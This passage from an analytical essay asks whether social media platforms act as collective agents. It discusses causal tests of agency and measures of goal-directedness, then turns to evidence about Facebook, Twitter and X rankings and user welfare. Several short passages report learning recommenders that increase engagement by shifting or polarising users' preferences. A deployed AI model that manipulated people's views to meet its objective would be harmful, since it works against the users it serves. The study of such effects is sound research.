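Another imaginary company, Wonka, also poisons a river, but it doesn't know that its waste is harmful and has no reason to check. Neither company could have acted on the harm, yet we excuse only Wonka. Piovarchy explains the difference by the judgement each company's action expresses. ACME knows the poison will hurt people and dumps it anyway, which shows that it doesn't count their suffering as a reason to stop, whereas Wonka has made no such judgement. According to this view, called attributionism, blame is a protest against an objectionable judgement, even if the agent couldn't have made a better one.

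One could object that the villagers should blame the founders for creating such a company, or blame ACME for an earlier decision that left it blind. Piovarchy replies that the villagers are angry about the poison, and that perhaps nobody could have foreseen this harm when that decision was made. Many philosophers also think it unfair to blame anyone for what they couldn't avoid, because blame is painful. Piovarchy thinks this matters less for groups, which can't feel the pain of guilt, but accepts that some readers won't share the intuition about ACME.

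ACME is to blame because it knows about the harm and gives it no weight. The same argument doesn't apply to the collective, even if the collective is an agent that goes on promoting harmful videos and has no way to consider the harm. A scoring formula without a term for lost sleep doesn't express the judgement that sleep is unimportant, just as it doesn't express a judgement about the phases of the moon by leaving them out. Many users know that the videos keep them awake, and the software predicts that they will watch, but nothing in the collective combines that knowledge with the prediction and concludes that the lost sleep doesn't matter.

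The collective is closer to Wonka in this respect, but unlike Wonka, it has nobody who could read a letter about the river. The operating company does have people who could. If its researchers report that a ranking rule is harming teenagers, and its managers keep the rule because it raises watch time, the company is in ACME's position.

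## Formal tests for a collective agent

A collective that cannot weigh reasons could still be an agent in the same weaker sense as the robot with the cylinders. Computer scientists have proposed several tests of whether attributing a goal to a system improves predictions of what it does.

Much of the work on formal tests for collective agency is motivated by AI safety. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as something that a system of interacting parts does and none of its parts does individually. It distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. Building a mound is an emergent capability of a termite colony, because no termite can build one alone. It is also an emergent goal if attributing it to the colony helps to predict what the colony does, while attributing it to a single termite does not. Hammond and colleagues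 imagine a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out posts people dislike, but together they systematically shift users' political views. A test for collective agency should distinguish whether this shift is a goal of the group or a side effect.

### Replacing a group with one decision-maker

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for groups. They treat a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, which replaces the group with one rational decision-maker, correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone intervenes to change the situation. Like interpretivism, this test depends on successful prediction and not on what happens inside the group.

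The test starts from a causal game, a model that shows which variables affect which others and marks some as decisions and some as payoffs. In a model of a shop, for example, the price is a decision, the weather is a chance event, and the profit is a payoff. Every variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on the variables that affect it. The mechanism of a decision is the decision-maker's policy, which can change when other mechanisms change. If customers become more sensitive to prices, the shopkeeper may start charging less.

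A policy is a best response if no other policy would do better in the circumstances. Let *c* be the context, meaning all the other mechanisms in the model, and let *U* be a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A policy π is a best response in context *c* if

π ∈ argmax over π′ of E[*U* | π′, *c*]

so that no alternative π′ has a higher expected utility. A decision-maker is an agent with respect to *U* if its policy is a best response in every context.

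This definition alone would let in everything. If *U* assigns the same number to all outcomes, every policy is a best response, and a rock is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that behaves differently in at least two contexts, *c* and *c*′, even when it receives the same inputs:

P(*S* | inputs, *c*) ≠ P(*S* | inputs, *c*′)

where *S* is the decision.

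The remaining idea is causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it gives the same predictions, including under interventions. For example, a model of a household's electricity bill can replace all the appliances with one number, total consumption, as long as every unit of electricity costs the same. If electricity is cheaper at night, the simple model fails, because running the washing machine at midnight instead of during the day lowers the bill without changing total consumption.

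To state this exactly, we need two translations. One, τ, turns the values of the detailed variables *V* into values of the simple variables *V*\*. The other, ω, turns interventions in the detailed model into interventions in the simple one. The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω can translate,

P(τ(*V*) | do(*y*)) = P\*(*V*\* | do(ω(*y*)))

We get the same answer whether we intervene in the detailed model and then simplify, or simplify and then intervene. The abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simple model also corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

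### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its goal is accuracy. The actor chooses an action, and its goal is a high rating from the critic. Neither part has the goal of maximising the reward itself.

Suppose an actor can go left or right. Going left leads to room 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise to room 0, while going right leads to room 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to room 0. Room 1 contains a reward with probability 0.7, and room 0 with probability 0.1. An accurate critic rates left at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 and right at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the two rooms' reward probabilities, the critic's ratings become 0.58 for left and 0.16 for right, and the actor goes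 left.

A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities, so the simpler model is a strong abstraction of the pair. This explains why the pair acts as if it had an incentive to influence which room they end up in, even though a standard method for analysing single agents implies that neither the actor nor the critic has one.

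The simpler model contains only the action, the room and the reward, so it omits the critic. If someone broke the critic, the pair would stop maximising reward, and the model could not represent the cause. The pair is therefore a single agent under changes to its surroundings, but not under every change to its parts.

### Ruling out a higher-level agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a proposition that can rule out collective agency. Suppose a simple model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one and contains a decision *S*\*. Then *S*\* does not belong to a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

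- The translation keeps different inputs to the decision distinct.
- The detailed mechanisms behind the decision are fixed, so they never respond to changes in other mechanisms.

In the proof, any two contexts in the simple model correspond to interventions in the detailed one. The fixed mechanisms respond to the same inputs in the same way after both interventions. Since the translation loses no information about those inputs, the decision in the simple model also responds to them in the same way in both contexts, so it never adapts.

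A video feed whose engineers have stopped retraining its model could meet these conditions. It might always recommend football to people with a history of watching football, and gardening to people with a history of watching gardening. If gardeners replace the football fans, the feed fills with gardening videos, although its rule hasn't changed. An observer who knew that people had opened the app, but not what they had watched before, could mistake this for adaptation, an error that the condition about inputs prevents.

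The proposition would then show that the software is not a non-trivial agent. It would leave open whether the software and its users together are one, since users still change their habits.

### Countries as collective agents

To test the framework on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The researchers intervened by making some citizens value pollution less, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tried to predict the results with a simpler model in which each country is one agent with preferences of its own.

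The paper compares three ways of voting. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Under median voting, it chooses the middle vote. Under a random dictator, it picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new sets. Their baseline always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

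| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was guaranteed in principle because a country that maximises its citizens' total benefit is an agent by construction. The small remaining error comes from estimation. The random dictator fails because the country's goal changes unpredictably from one draw to the next, even though the country acts exactly as one person would once it has drawn its dictator.

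Median voting is the most interesting case, because nothing in the method guarantees that the country will behave like one agent. But the test was lenient. In the simpler model, a country's pollution is

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*

where *Q* is the world total, α represents how much the country gains from polluting, and δ how strongly it reacts to the total. The network chose α for all five countries after seeing the interventions on all 1,000 citizens. Whatever the five pollution levels are, setting each country's α to 2(*q* + δ*Q*) reproduces them exactly. The low error therefore shows that a network can learn how the interventions affect pollution, which is weaker than showing that each country acts as an agent.

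In a stricter test, only a country's own citizens could affect its α. The model would then have to predict how the other four countries react when a tax changes preferences in one. It would also help to compare the results with those of a network that predicts pollution directly, without attributing goals to anyone, because beating a constant guess doesn't show that the goals are needed. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that favours simplicity over realism.

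### A toy recommender

The following example applies the same method to an imaginary recommender system. Its numbers are invented, and it does not model a real platform.

The software consists of a predictor and a sorter. The predictor estimates how many minutes a user would watch each video, and engineers train it only to be accurate. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the user's average watch time for that video. The sorter puts the video with the highest estimate first. Neither part has the goal of increasing watch time. The predictor would do just as well if people watched very little, as long as it predicted this correctly, and the sorter would sort any list of numbers.

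Together, the predictor and the sorter show the video that the user will watch longest. Suppose a user watches football for 10 minutes and cooking for 6, so the feed shows football. When the season ends, the user watches football for only 2 minutes. The predictor learns this from new data, and the sorter puts cooking first. A single agent that maximised watch time would make the same choices before and after the change, so the pair passes the test in the same way as the actor and the critic.

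However, the predictor needs data about videos the feed isn't showing. Suppose the user develops a taste for gardening and would now watch it for 12 minutes, but the predictor's old estimate is 1 minute. If the feed never shows gardening, the estimate never improves, and the pair keeps choosing cooking. The simpler model would wrongly predict a switch to gardening. Describing the pair as one agent is more accurate when the feed experiments more with unfamiliar videos.

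In this example, the software is the agent, and the users are part of the world it adapts to, like the rooms that contain the reward.

### Users with aims of their own

To include the user in the agent, we have to replace both the software and the user with one decision-maker. Suppose the software offers either a documentary or a serial full of cliffhangers, and the user either watches it or goes to bed. The table shows how much better or worse off the user is from watching than from going to bed.

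| | Documentary | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes, if the user watches | 20 | 60 |
| Benefit on an ordinary night | 3 | 1 |
| Benefit on the night before an exam | 1 | −1 |

On an ordinary night the user would watch either the serial or the documentary, so the software offers the serial. If it has learned that the user would refuse the serial before an exam, it offers the documentary then.

No single decision-maker with an obvious goal would do both. If its goal were watch time, it would choose the serial and watch it even before the exam. If its goal were the user's benefit, it would choose the documentary even on an ordinary night. A weighted sum of the two goals wouldn't explain the behaviour either, because the exam lowers the benefit of both programmes by 2 and so can't make a decision-maker who preferred the serial switch to the documentary.

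We could still invent a goal that fits, such as getting as much watch time as possible without leaving the user worse off than they would be in bed. But this is the software's goal with the user's veto added as a constraint, so it is no simpler than a model with two parties. It is easier to treat the software as the only decision-maker and the user's refusal as a fact about the world, and this model predicts what happens on both nights.

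Treating the user and the software as a single decision-maker would give better predictions if both ranked the outcomes in the same way. But even a shared goal may not be enough. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a small game that we can apply to a video creator and a feed. The creator makes videos about either football or gardening, and the feed promotes one or the other. Each gets 1 if both choose football, 2 if both choose gardening, and 0 if they choose differently.

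A single agent would choose gardening for both. But if the author and the feed have settled on football, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. The single-agent model then predicts the wrong outcome, even though the two want exactly the same thing. The problem disappears if each assumes the other will adapt to its choice. An author who expects the feed to follow will make gardening videos. Whether the two form a collective agent depends on both what they want and how they reason about each other.

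### Testing whether a system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already suggested in *Discovering Agents* that the actor and the critic could be described as one agent, but they didn't explain why the description was valid. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will learn to go left if someone moves the cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't meet the definition, because it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

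By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, although Cristianini and colleagues call it autonomous. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Likewise, a trained model that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but its training process is. On a platform, that process includes the operating company's engineers, so this test tends to include the company in the agent.

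The test also helps separate goals from side effects such as drained phone batteries. Suppose a new phone uses hardly any power to play videos. If the feed's recommendations stay the same, draining batteries isn't one of its goals. Kenton and colleagues check whether a system pursues a variable for its own sake by cutting that variable off from its further effects. If a feed promotes clicks only because they lead to longer viewing, it should stop adapting to what produces clicks once clicks no longer affect viewing.

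Kenton and colleagues apply their method theoretically to a recommender system that other researchers had proposed. The system maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers commonly build such models from records of past behaviour, so the predictions, and therefore the system's policy, depend on how people's opinions change in response to recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, such a system influences people in a goal-directed way.

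Their procedure can also identify two agents as one. When a human and a robot assistant have the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and attribute it to the example breaking one of their assumptions. The same error could occur with a user and a feed that have exactly the same goal, so a single-agent result would not be good evidence that they form a collective agent.

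### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For one decision with *n* options, the score is

max over π of E[log π(choice | inputs) − log(1/*n*)]

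where π ranges over policies that are as random as possible for a given level of success at the goal. The random policy scores 0.

A mouse that can go left or right might go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model of its behaviour gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A feed choosing between two videos would also score 0.19 for watch time if 80% of the time it picked the one users would watch for longer.

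A feed that always picked the *less* watchable video would still score 0.69, because consistently avoiding something is as predictable as pursuing it. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so if researchers scored users' choices together with the software's, a higher total would not by itself be evidence of a collective agent.

The score also cannot always identify a system's final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one variable only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. For example, a feed that affects advertising revenue only through watch time will score at least as high for watch time as for revenue, even if engineers designed it to make money.

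The choice of variables matters even more. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so researchers have to measure it against something else. If they leave out the variable the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that might be trying to influence users' preferences in some unknown way. Their method can search for the goal that best predicts the behaviour, but only among the variables they included.

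*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour alone can identify a goal only under strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must see everything relevant and be able to design those environments. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models, so the study also looks for representations of the goal inside the model. A realist about agency would welcome this approach, but applying it to a platform would again direct attention to the software.

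### Whether the answer depends on the observer

All these methods require someone to choose a boundary and a set of variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from the view that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and together these choices make up what they call a reference frame. For example, we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, unless we adopt a principle that excludes such goals.

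If they are right, the candidates for agency on a platform, from the software alone to the larger agent that includes the company, correspond to different frames.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet there is still a fact about how fast a train is moving relative to the ground. The objection would be decisive if every frame were equally good. Abel and colleagues leave the exact definition of a frame to later work, but they suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, the toy exam example favours drawing the boundary around the software.

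### Applying the tests to a real platform

No published study seems to have applied any of these tests to a real platform. Kenton and colleagues analysed their recommender as a diagram, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in a grid of 40 squares. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, though swarms of simple robots had built structures together as termites do. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) has since measured whether groups of language models act as integrated units or as loose collections. But a group can be well integrated without having a goal, and these groups contained no human users.

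*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) used causal diagrams to analyse how a recommender could increase engagement by changing users' preferences. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a learning algorithm in a simulation did this by polarising users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones succeed more consistently. In that simulation, the algorithm is the agent and it changes the users. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) models a recommender and a user influencing each other over time, and uses the model to define measures for audits. Such a model could be a starting point for a test of collective agency, although it was built for a different purpose.

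MacDermott and colleagues' score requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, which only the company operating the platform can easily do. The company already runs experiments on its users, so it could change the ranking objective in some countries, let authors and viewers adapt for several months, and compare the results with predictions made in advance. One set of predictions would treat the software and users as a single agent, another would treat only the software as an agent, and a third would come from a statistical model without goals. To support the idea of a collective agent, the first set would need to be the most accurate for changes that weren't used to choose the collective's supposed goal, since otherwise defenders of the idea could always find a goal that fits.

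## Whether platforms pursue goals that no participant holds

The formal tests would need new experiments on a platform, but a simpler test can use existing evidence. According to Pettit, a mark of having a goal is that a system takes corrective action when the goal is frustrated, as when the robot sets a fallen cylinder upright. Companies have changed their rankings many times, and researchers have switched rankings on and off, so we can look at what happened when engagement, outrage or some other outcome fell.

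### Goals and side effects

An air conditioner cools a room and drips water onto the pavement. If someone opens a window, the machine runs longer to keep the room cool, but it doesn't adjust to keep dripping when the air is too dry. By Pettit's test, cooling is a goal and dripping is a side effect, even though the machine does both reliably. Cristianini and colleagues' looser definition would count both as goals.

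An outcome can persist despite an attempt to prevent it without being a goal. The attempt may have been too weak, or the outcome may have a second cause that nobody removed. To show that outrage is a goal, we would need to find that a fall in outrage changes something on the platform, and that this change brings the outrage back. We would also need to know who or what makes the change. If the operating company's staff make it, the goal may be only the company's.

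### Who counts as a participant

Cristianini and colleagues call the people inside a social machine its "participants", and on a video platform these are the users. In one of their examples, each user is looking for information while the system as a whole maximises advertising revenue. If only users are participants, engagement easily qualifies as a goal that no participant holds, since hardly anyone opens an app to raise its watch time. Hardly any shopper goes to a supermarket to raise its profits either, but we can explain why supermarkets pursue profit by the fact that their owners want the money, without supposing that the shop and its customers form an agent.

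If the company counts as a participant, engagement is no longer an example of a goal that no participant holds, because the company wants it. For a platform to pursue a goal of its own, there must then be an outcome that neither the users nor the company wants, and that the system restores when something reduces it. Outrage and compulsive use are the most likely candidates.

### How Facebook responded when engagement fell

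In 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes an internal memo in which a data scientist recalled that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined".

The company acted anyway, and in little more than a month its staff devised a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. They began to rank the News Feed by it in early 2018. According to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they chose the weights using experiments, their own judgement and surveys of over 69,000 people in five countries. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without any text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment was worth 30. The staff multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people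 merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment could count as significant just by being more than a few words long, so an insult could score as many points as a message of condolence.

The company publicly explained the change as a way to improve people's well-being. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), a post from the month before the announcement, said that the company wanted a place for meaningful interactions with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook as a result. The internal documents also give the fall in engagement as a motive, and the change worked in this respect, since comments fell more slowly and more people used Facebook each day. It is less clear whether people spent less time there. Hagey and Horwitz report that they did, but a 2019 research note that Metz describes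 lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose.

The company's later corrections are better evidence of its goal than its announcements. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They concluded that relying less on MSI and recommending more videos could make up the loss, and by the end of September the company was using a similar mixture in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team decided that MSI no longer helped increase visits and that ranking public content was a better strategy. Staff moved from comments to videos to public posts as each method stopped working, much as the robot takes a different route to each fallen cylinder.

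Facebook was slower to respond when users' well-being suffered. In summer 2018, repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Staff later proposed to stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, because such posts were often false or divisive. The company did this for civic and health information in spring 2020. But according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it if the engagement metric MSI fell materially. Well-being may have been one of the company's goals, but engagement took priority when the two conflicted.

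This correction is strong evidence of a goal, but the company's staff made it. In 2017, engagement fell until the company stepped in, even though the software and its users were still responding to each other. If the software and users together had engagement as a goal, they were failing to reach it and had no way to reverse the decline. A larger agent that includes the company could reverse it, but so could the company alone.

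### Facebook and the angry reaction

The new formula also seems to have made posts and comments on Facebook angrier. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One of them, a list about white people, had received 16,000 comments, many from readers arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching an audience. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and websites got more clicks when the comments on them were negative. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts rose from 50% to 80% after the change.

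Most of this evidence comes from people who had reasons to blame Facebook, or from comparisons over time without a control group. A security firm counted 43% more insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics over 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise. The tracking company NewsWhip found many angry reactions and divisive topics on Facebook in 2019, but Nieman Lab, which reported the analysis, cautions that such content might have risen even if the ranking had not promoted it.

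Even if the formula made people angrier, probably no one at the company wanted it to. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that Facebook used emoji reactions as signals to push more emotional and provocative content. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* replied that the company gave the same extra weight to all five new reactions, including "love" and "haha", and that the effect on anger was unintended. But at least one employee had foreseen the effect and asked colleagues whether the weights would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones.

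The company first reduced the weight of the angry reaction from 5 to 1.5 and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether anger was a goal. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. If the software and users had been pursuing anger, we would expect it to return by another route. For example, the software might have promoted posts that attracted furious comments until anger returned to its old level. Nieman Lab reports no such recovery. However, it doesn't report how long the data scientists monitored the effects or whether the comments became calmer, so the findings support the view that anger was a by-product without proving it.

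Another attempt to suppress harmful posts failed because the penalty was too small for the highest-scoring posts. If the software classified a post as bad, it could halve the post's score. But some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of the feed. Nothing had adapted to the company's efforts, though to a user the platform might have seemed to be resisting them.

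Political parties provide a better example of correction. According to the company's researchers, Spanish parties felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning" and said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly. Suppose one of them goes back to writing about policy. Fewer people see its posts, its staff notice, and they return to the attacks. Negativity falls and then rises again, although no party wants a nastier campaign.

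However, the staff noticed the fall in the party's audience. We could test whether they were trying to restore the audience or the attacks by changing one without the other. If Facebook gave posts about policy as large an audience as attacks, the staff would have no reason to bring the attacks back. If attacks stopped drawing an audience and pictures of puppies drew one, they would post pictures of puppies. Each party's goal is therefore to gain an audience for itself.

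### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Publishers and parties can tell us what the ranking rewarded, but not whether readers wanted it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared what Twitter showed its users in February 2023 with what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

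The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied for tweets in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
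| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So the company was getting more engagement from a feed whose political tweets were angrier than its users wanted.

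Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Many people therefore seem content to read outrage that agrees with them. However, the researchers had few tweets to choose from, and readers might have welcomed civil posts by opponents if there had been more of them.

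*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found an even wider gap among young adults. Participants said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they assembled for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Ranking by engagement therefore moved feeds away from what these participants chose, whereas ranking by a merely noisy measure of what they wanted should have moved feeds somewhat closer.

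Both studies support the idea that a platform can produce something its users don't want. They don't show that the platform pursues that outcome, because they compare different selections of posts without giving the software or the people writing them time to react. Milli and colleagues point out that if writers respond by learning to write what the ranking favours, even the chronological feed will become angrier, so their audit would understate the ranking's long-term effect.

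### A platform its users would rather not have

People may also keep using a platform that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in an experiment on TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), and describe it further in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up each app for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because some of them might later receive a real offer based on their answers.

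The researchers then asked students how much they would value having everyone taking part at their university, themselves included, give up the app together. On average, students went from demanding payment to being willing to pay.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student gives it up | Users would need $55 | Users would need $47 |
| The researchers also ask others to give it up | Users would need $39 | Users would need $37 |
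| Everyone taking part gives it up | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and nonusers | Students would pay $43 | Students would pay $9 |

The number of people in this position depends on how we count them. By the amounts they named, 60% of TikTok's users and 46% of Instagram's would be better off if everyone stopped. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% said yes about TikTok and 57% about Instagram. Only 5% of respondents said yes about Maps, a non-social app included for comparison. Whether TikTok or Instagram looks worse depends on the measure, but on both measures a third or more of each app's users would rather be without it. College students are not typical of all users, and the figures for older people could be quite different.

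People who wish an app away seem to keep using it more from fear of missing out than from compulsion. When the researchers asked such users why they stayed, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason, while addiction was less common. A student who stays on Instagram because friends announce their parties there may be making a sensible choice in a bad situation. The experiment did not isolate the separate problem of people who can't stop scrolling.

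The social pressure that keeps people on an app weakens as others leave. A system trying to keep them there would need that pressure to get stronger, as an air conditioner works harder when a room gets hotter. The pressure can seem self-correcting when one person leaves, because a student who quits Instagram misses the parties, feels left out and comes back. But the average TikTok user needed to be paid $55 to leave alone and $39 when others might leave too. If enough users left, many of the rest would be glad to follow. The students and the software do nothing to make up for such a loss.

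The company wants people to use the app and has every reason to win back those who leave, for example by reminding them what their friends are posting. Many users would like to escape heavy use, but one participant, the company, is trying to bring it about. Heavy use therefore can't support the claim that the collective has a goal nobody holds.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Field experiments can show which outcomes depend on the ranking. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

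Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching a ranking algorithm off might not reverse the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance, and did not change their opinions.

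Neither switch affected affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other. People in the Twitter audit did think worse of their opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed, but they answered questions about each tweet in turn, whereas Gauthier and colleagues asked after several weeks, so perhaps the irritation doesn't last. Other researchers did change affective polarisation by moving hostile political posts up or down in X's feed, so the feed can influence it. But if the ranking that X actually used did not reliably polarise people, polarisation is a poor candidate for a goal, even by the generous standard of doing better than random.

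Elon Musk may have wanted the conservative shift, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on a platform owner's preferences. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Musk bought the company. The tilt therefore persisted through a change of owner, as an agent's goal might.

A simpler explanation is that the ranking still favours posts that get a lot of reactions. In the experiment, posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If conservative posts tend to attract more reactions, any owner who ranks by engagement will promote them, whether or not anyone on the platform intends it. To find out whether the tilt was a goal, the company would have to remove it, for instance by giving conservative and liberal posts equal exposure, and see whether anything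 brought it back.

The lasting effect on opinions doesn't supply this evidence, because nothing on the platform detected a decline in conservative opinion and worked to reverse it. The effect persists through the list of accounts a person follows, which stays changed after the ranked feed is turned off. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

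These experiments left everyone else's feed unchanged, so they can't show what would happen if a platform abolished ranking. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate the effect of giving everyone a chronological feed. On average, this reduced engagement by 1.5 retweets per user and spread attention more evenly among the accounts people already followed. But in about a third of the months studied, engagement went up. So even engagement, the outcome companies work hardest to maintain, may not always depend on ranking. The model shows users only accounts they had already retweeted. Because this leaves out new followers and new audiences, it can't be used to test whether people would find other ways to make up the lost engagement.

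### Similar harms without engagement ranking

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile drawn from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about the news, reposted one another and chose whom to follow.

Three familiar problems appeared. Users mostly followed people from their own party. A tenth of users collected at least three quarters of all followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems may come from how networks grow through emotional sharing, rather than mainly from ranking algorithms.

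Their description of these results as arising without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation isn't quite accurate, because half of each user's timeline consisted of posts by people the user didn't follow, and the software favoured posts that others had reposted a lot. A better test is the version in which recent posts replaced the popular ones. There the most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and 1 if a single user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But users still mainly followed members of their own party, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

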